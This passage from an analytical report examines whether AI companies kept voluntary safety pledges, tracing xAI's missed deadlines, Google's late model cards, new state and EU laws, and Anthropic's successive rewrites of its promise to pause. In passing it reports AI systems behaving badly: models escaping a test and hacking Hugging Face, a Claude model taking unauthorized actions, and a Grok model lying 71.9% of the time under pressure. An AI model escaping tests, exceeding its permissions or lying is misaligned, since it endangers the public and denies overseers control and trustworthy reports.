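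A decline seems most likely in public reporting, but Anthropic's practice probably had not changed when its promise became narrower. On its older page, Anthropic promised a report "with each new model release", and on its newer page it promises one with each new model family. But Anthropic also said on the older page, in a passage on child safety, that it published reports only for new families. It has since added regular reports on the risks of its models.

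Other companies may have become less open. Controlplane Labs, a blog, reports that the average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 41 in a single year, and that the share of companies submitting reports to it fell from 74% to 30%. These are the only figures for two dates that point clearly downward, but they are hard to apply to the White House promises because many of the index's 100 indicators cover subjects the companies never promised to disclose, such as training data and computing power. The two averages are also comparable only if the index used the same questions and companies in both years. Critics said Google's late report on a Gemini model in 2025 violated its Seoul commitments, but a single lapse does not settle whether companies have become less open.

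Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons and sources, so another team could rescore the eight promises with the same rubric.

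## The Seoul commitments of 2024

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had a deadline, which makes them easier to check. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

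### What the companies promised

Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In the text AGORA preserves, the companies also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk.

A company whose model reached a threshold would continue developing and deploying it only if the company judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. All sixteen companies made a pause commitment, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. According to METR, four of the twelve signatories that had published frameworks by December 2025 set no conditions for halting development.

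Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The commitments also cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails its rivals can argue that none of its models count. But even that company promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, as every signatory did.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published, makes it possible to sort the original sixteen:

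- Published by the Paris summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.
- Published late: xAI.
- Published something narrower: IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
- Published nothing by December 2025: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Nine of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline, and a tenth company published its framework late. Among the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax had not.

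A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise. Its assessment covered more than publication, and it named Meta, which had published its safety framework on time, along with Mistral and xAI.

The companies that fell short did so from the start, so their failures are not decay. But of the seven that had no full framework at the deadline, only xAI had produced one by the end of 2025. The other six had broken a public promise to two governments, and nothing made them catch up. Some had a fair excuse, because a company with no model near the frontier has little to write a framework about. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which had still not published full frameworks in mid-2026.

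### xAI's missed dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis from the Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The full framework finally appeared on 20 August, six months late, together with xAI's first model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

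The August framework did set a numerical limit, which most frameworks lack. xAI would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. The limit was very generous, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

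Within a week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the threshold. Gallagher writes that the model lied 71.9% of the time and that xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The framework's criterion, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, covers "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, since they often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the threshold.

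The threshold at least let outsiders show that Grok Code Fast 1 fell short. If xAI had promised only that its deployed models would be "sufficiently honest", nobody could have shown this.

### Google's late report

Google had published its framework well before the deadline, but it had trouble with a different part of the Seoul text, in which the companies affirmed a list of practices much like the White House's eight promises. One was to "publicly report model or system capabilities".

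On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". According to TIME, a Google product head said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run its safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for full launch. But days before, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

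Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. In Fortune, a governance expert called it "meager", and a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of detail on specific evaluations, which showed significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

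In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined the model. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

Google's three-week delay in reporting on its model did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which set no date for such reports. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. Its silence about outside testers is harder to defend, because the signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Google named some of its testers only five months later, in answer to a journalist. The parliamentarians asked Google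 to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, and to set a timetable for its reports. Either change would have made the next delay a clear breach.

Google was not the only company whose safety reporting was thin or late. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, pointed to Meta's equally thin card for Llama 4 and to OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the tool's safety report, the same gap as Google's.

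A similar question arose in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but Gallagher reports that the company first pointed to its evaluation of the older model and mentioned additional tests only when asked again. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that people had been using a new model for seven days without a model card. That gap is shorter than the earlier 22 days, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

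### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish its safety framework on time but promise very little in it. To check for this, one research team scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and responds to risks, and who in the company is responsible.

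Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The most common fault was vagueness. The researchers often could not predict from a framework what a company would do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or determine later whether it had kept its word. Low scores are not surprising, given that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But the researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the gap comes from companies not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

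These scores measure documents at a single date. The best available source on change over time is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and grades the leading companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

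| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same, but the decline is less clear than it seems from those counts. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute kept 35 of its earlier indicators but added two, on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered grades without any change in conduct. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators.

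Another indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to ban developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that disagrees loses credit even if it tests its models carefully. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns, and quotes Mistral's complaint that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights.

### Weaker pause commitments

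The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is the index's most important finding, and it depends less on the graders' opinions because anyone can check it by comparing versions of the frameworks.

Google DeepMind's updated framework covers dangers that earlier versions left out, including manipulation of users, misaligned models, and models used only internally. But since February 2025, Google has written that its adoption of the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The index urges the company to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and adds that it remains unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

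Meta's first framework, published just before the Paris summit, committed Meta to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level of risk. The institute now lists Meta among the four companies that have weakened or dropped such pledges. Yet Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place, partly because its newer framework has more detail on how it identifies risks. Both companies' frameworks now demand less in the situations where keeping a promise would be hardest, though they would look stronger if judged by the number of topics they cover.

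A competitor clause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for what rivals do. The companies can reply that the text lets their approaches "evolve" if they publish their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have still endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that all such calls depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms each can verify, and that nobody has defined what would trigger or end the pause.

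### From promise to law

While the pause commitments weakened, legislators in California, New York and the European Union were making other parts of the Seoul promise compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the three sets of rules, all of which require large developers to have a safety framework.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

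New York's RAISE Act is similar. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must register with a new state office. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public won't be able to get the incident reports through the state's public records law. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

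The EU's Code of Practice is formally voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it meets the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in other ways. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must write a framework whose risk tiers include at least one level of ability no current model has reached. They must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier those models have already reached.

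| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

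Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in early 2026, so California's maximum fine is less than two millionths of the company's value. Anthropic's revenue was then approaching an annual rate of $20 billion. An EU fine of three percent of that would be $600 million, which is large enough for the company to notice. The EU can also inspect models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

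None of the three systems has a strong way to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law because California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more hopeful. It says the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies power to check them, but that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The EU had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

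### Enforcement so far

The first alleged violation of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with "High" cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to word those commitments ambiguously.

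In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Supporters of California's law had this sort of event in mind, but the state decided that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law might not have covered the hack either, because that law counts loss of control as a critical incident when it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

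California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deceptive safety statements and public nuisance, legal ideas far older than SB 53. If the deception claim succeeds, a court could punish any company for what it said about safety, even where no law had required it to say anything.

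In December, Bonta and a state senator proposed a tougher law that would include "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

New York has not yet enforced its RAISE Act because the law has not taken effect. The state opened registration on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

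The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them a week later and counts more than 30 recipients. By October the Commission faced its first enforcement test, over incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

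### Did the legal parts hold up better?

xAI offers the neatest comparison. It missed the Paris deadline and then its own, neither of which carried a penalty. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) had a framework that it described as compliant ready on 30 December. The test is not quite fair to the voluntary deadlines, because by December xAI already had its August framework to work from. Still, the company that had been six months late for two governments was two days early for a law.

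The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached. Neither of the two American laws requires a company to promise a pause, and four of those five companies weakened their pause commitments. The EU Code goes further. Its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

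This is close to the comparison a study of decay needs, between an enforced promise and an unenforced one, and it suggests that enforcement helps. But the enforced promise is also much easier to keep. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, while a pause could lose a company its lead. Gallagher writes that legislators built on the industry's existing frameworks because nothing stronger could pass, so the law may have secured mainly what companies were already prepared to do.

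The law has also improved companies' paperwork more than their conduct. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think both arose after SB 53 took effect and concerned whether a company had followed a framework that the law required it to follow. No court has ruled on either dispute.

Making promises binding may even have encouraged companies to promise less. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, shortly before the law came into force. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied. The more demanding Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic was free to drop that policy's promise to pause, which it did two months later.

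## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause took effect on 19 September 2023 and ended on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made the promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has gone through nine versions. The company keeps them all online with a log of changes, so outsiders can follow this promise more closely than most.

### Levels, conditions and an escape clause

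The policy tied its if-then commitments to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter with each level. When a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move up a level. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not do so in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

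Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away. For those higher levels, the company had in effect promised to pause if it failed to meet requirements it had not yet written.

Even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help with the defense. A competitor that was merely careless would not have qualified.

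### Version 2 loosens the rules

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own record and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

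None of these lapses was serious, but Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules it had failed to follow. Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. The company wrote that one lesson of the first year was that it needed to "incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

Anthropic also changed how it would respond to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Under version 1, such a model would have triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2, it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability did not justify ASL-3 at the threshold it had first set.

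The promise to pause remained in the policy through all this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both call the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

But the escape clause grew much wider. Williams and Freund quote the new wording, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe, only nearly as advanced as Anthropic and less careful. A company that considers itself the most careful developer could say that of almost any close rival.

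Anthropic did not draw attention to this change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has eleven entries for version 2.0, which the company calls the most notable changes, and none mentions the escape clause.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The main test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. The company was not certain that its models had passed the threshold for helping to make weapons, but it acted as a precaution because it could no longer make a strong case that they had not. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons.

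Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these methods and that the cost was reasonable. This is the best evidence that the promise affected what the company did. The promise never forced a pause, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it decided it needed them.

The company had also made the standard easier to meet. Until that month, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a hostile government. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons-related misuse would more likely come from users who got around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it began applying the standard.

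Version 2.1 had made a similar change in March, dropping a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. That commitment would probably have required tests for ASL-4 two months later, when ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic explained this change too, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026 the next threshold, AI R&D-4, was close. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence.

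Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only the next one up, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It made an argument like the affirmative case a recommendation for the whole industry. It did the same with protecting model weights from theft by governments, which the old policy had required at ASL-4.

Anthropic also removed the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum, along with the officer who oversees the policy and a channel for staff to report violations. It added a Risk Report, due every three to six months, that assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as "hard commitments".

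The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. The table shows what Anthropic committed to do under each version if it had a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards.

| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
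| A close rival has weaker safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Evidence about rivals is unclear | Pause | Pause | No duty to delay |

The last row probably matters most in practice, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. In version 3.4, Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

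The duty to delay is also narrower than the table suggests. It covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not trigger the duty.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic first argued that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models came out before the results did. The ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that a company can persuade governments to act by announcing that a model has crossed a threshold. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, since Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and responded by turning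 on the safeguards.

The company had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the stricter levels applied. It wrote that federal policy had instead shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund reply that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

Anthropic also argued that no single company could build the strictest safeguards. It cited the think tank RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". But Anthropic had promised either to build the safeguards or to stop, so it could still keep its promise by stopping.

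The argument therefore depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. In the new policy, the company predicted that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Whether this is true depends on how much a careful company at the frontier improves its rivals' conduct and how much it speeds them up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts both effects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that leading lets Anthropic improve other companies' conduct, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

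OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies copied its weapons classifiers. But the two labs later added clauses tied to what competitors do. Anthropic dropped its promise because of a forecast that it would pause while reckless rivals raced ahead, a situation it conceded in the policy "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund report another reason, less obvious and perhaps better than the others. If a company must make a ruinous pause when it crosses a threshold, it has a motive to deny crossing it, which would give the public a falsely reassuring picture. A company that can admit to a dangerous model without having to stop might be more candid.

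### The critics' case

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the biggest change a "move away from implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and thought sufficient regulation unlikely.

Critics dispute the word "implied". Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic explicitly described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though the escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct that impression, and that some people now trust its other commitments less.

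Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, went further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases" in the new policy. He pointed out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. His criticism is a little too strong, because the ASL-3 safeguards are still a firm commitment, but it is fair about anything more dangerous than the models of 2025.

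Before Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have been a scandal and might have brought in regulators. Now the company can conclude in a published Risk Report that the danger is too high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause the same alarm.

They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on rivals a year before Anthropic released version 3.0 in 2026. DeepMind may have followed the wider escape clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, four months before DeepMind's own, but there is no evidence that it did.

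Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but on balance came to accept it. Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly, and they thought dropping it openly was the most honest option. They were less worried partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If well-informed observers already doubted the promise, removing it did less damage, but it had also been giving the public less protection than its wording suggested.

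### Have the new promises held?

Anthropic has published four smaller revisions since February. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as current. Some of the changes strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose whenever it has removed something from the public version of a report.

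Other changes weakened Anthropic's commitments. The company had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July, it has had to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal cuts. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It also allowed each report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days earlier, and acknowledged that this would make its standard easier to meet.

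Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research twice. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. A footnote in version 3.4 shows how demanding this is. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' gains into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

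In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if the overall rate of progress stays level, even when AI is doing much of the work. For example, if progress would have slowed to a threefold yearly gain without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway improvement, not a steady trend.

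Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on schedule so far. The first appeared with version 3.0 in February, and the *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, close to the six-month limit. METR then reviewed the section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The rules did not yet require an outside review, so here Anthropic did more than it had promised.

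Anthropic has also met several Roadmap goals. By 2 April it had started two ambitious security research projects and finished a report on how long it should keep user data. In February it had set a goal to build a method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that would match everything outside participants found in its bug bounty program. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI development should go.

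Anthropic chose these goals, described them in advance as achievable, and judged for itself whether it had met them. Still, it finished one of the harder goals three months early, which a company that had lost interest in its policy would be unlikely to do.

### Pausing only if rivals do

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in a blog post that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), it wanted leading companies to stop together and verify one another's compliance, and did not offer to stop alone. Quartz also reported its warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", a comparison with Cold War arms control agreements.

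OpenAI argued the day before Anthropic's post that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would also support a pause only if other companies joined.

If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both keep their word whether they pause together or both carry on. For them to stop carrying on and pause, one has to go first or a government has to set a date for everyone. The statements of 2026 are therefore much weaker than Anthropic's 2023 promise, which did not depend on other companies pausing unless the escape clause applied.

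### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic stopped some work in 2026, after dropping its promise to do so. In late July it reported two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. It then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

In November, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on "what we expect from future models", and that a day earlier it had judged, though it was uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold.

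Anthropic declared the threshold met before any current model had clearly met it, which gives some support to the argument that a company will be more candid once crossing a threshold no longer forces it to stop. But Anthropic was also writing a prospectus, and the law punishes misleading statements to investors, so securities law may explain its candor better than version 3.0 does.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The new duties to delay apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards, and it could hardly be sure of either. Version 2.2 would have required the company to finish the matching safeguards before training or releasing models at that level, unless it used the escape clause.

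On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

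This looks a lot like what the old promise required, except that Anthropic decides when to start, what counts as enough progress, and when to resume. Version 3.1 had stated that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So investors did not lose confidence over a short pause on its own, though six weeks is little evidence of how they would react to the long pause that Anthropic feared in February.

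In the same essay, Amodei called for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would bind everyone. His call for it fits the company's claim that it dropped the promise because of its rivals, not because it had stopped believing in the idea.

### An open rewrite, made early

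Of the five events that can look like decay, this case is mainly a promise openly rewritten to demand less. Anthropic announced version 3.0 and kept the old text online beside the new. The lapses of 2024 were breaches, but they were small and the company reported them itself. The widening of the escape clause in 2024 was less open, because readers had to compare two footnotes to find it. The promise did not expire, and no law has replaced it.

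Anthropic weakened the promise in steps from 2024 to 2026, but its follow-through did not clearly decline. It met the requirement that came due in May 2025, has kept the ASL-3 safeguards in place since then, and delayed a model in November 2026 although its policy did not require the delay.

Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard policies of this kind once they became inconvenient. The prediction was wrong about Anthropic's policy as a whole, which the company still has, spends money on and has added to. It was nearly right about the inconvenient parts, and the timing supports it. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests two months before it would probably have needed them, exempted insider theft in the month when the security standard took effect, and abolished the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule it out.

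Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change to its promise, and some of the reasons were good. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before it faced that situation, so nobody can now find out whether it would have kept the original.

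## OpenAI's promises on computing power, testing and military use

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, this promise began to cost money at once. Compute means computing power, which for an AI company is time on scarce, expensive chips that could otherwise train the next product.

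### A fifth of the computing power

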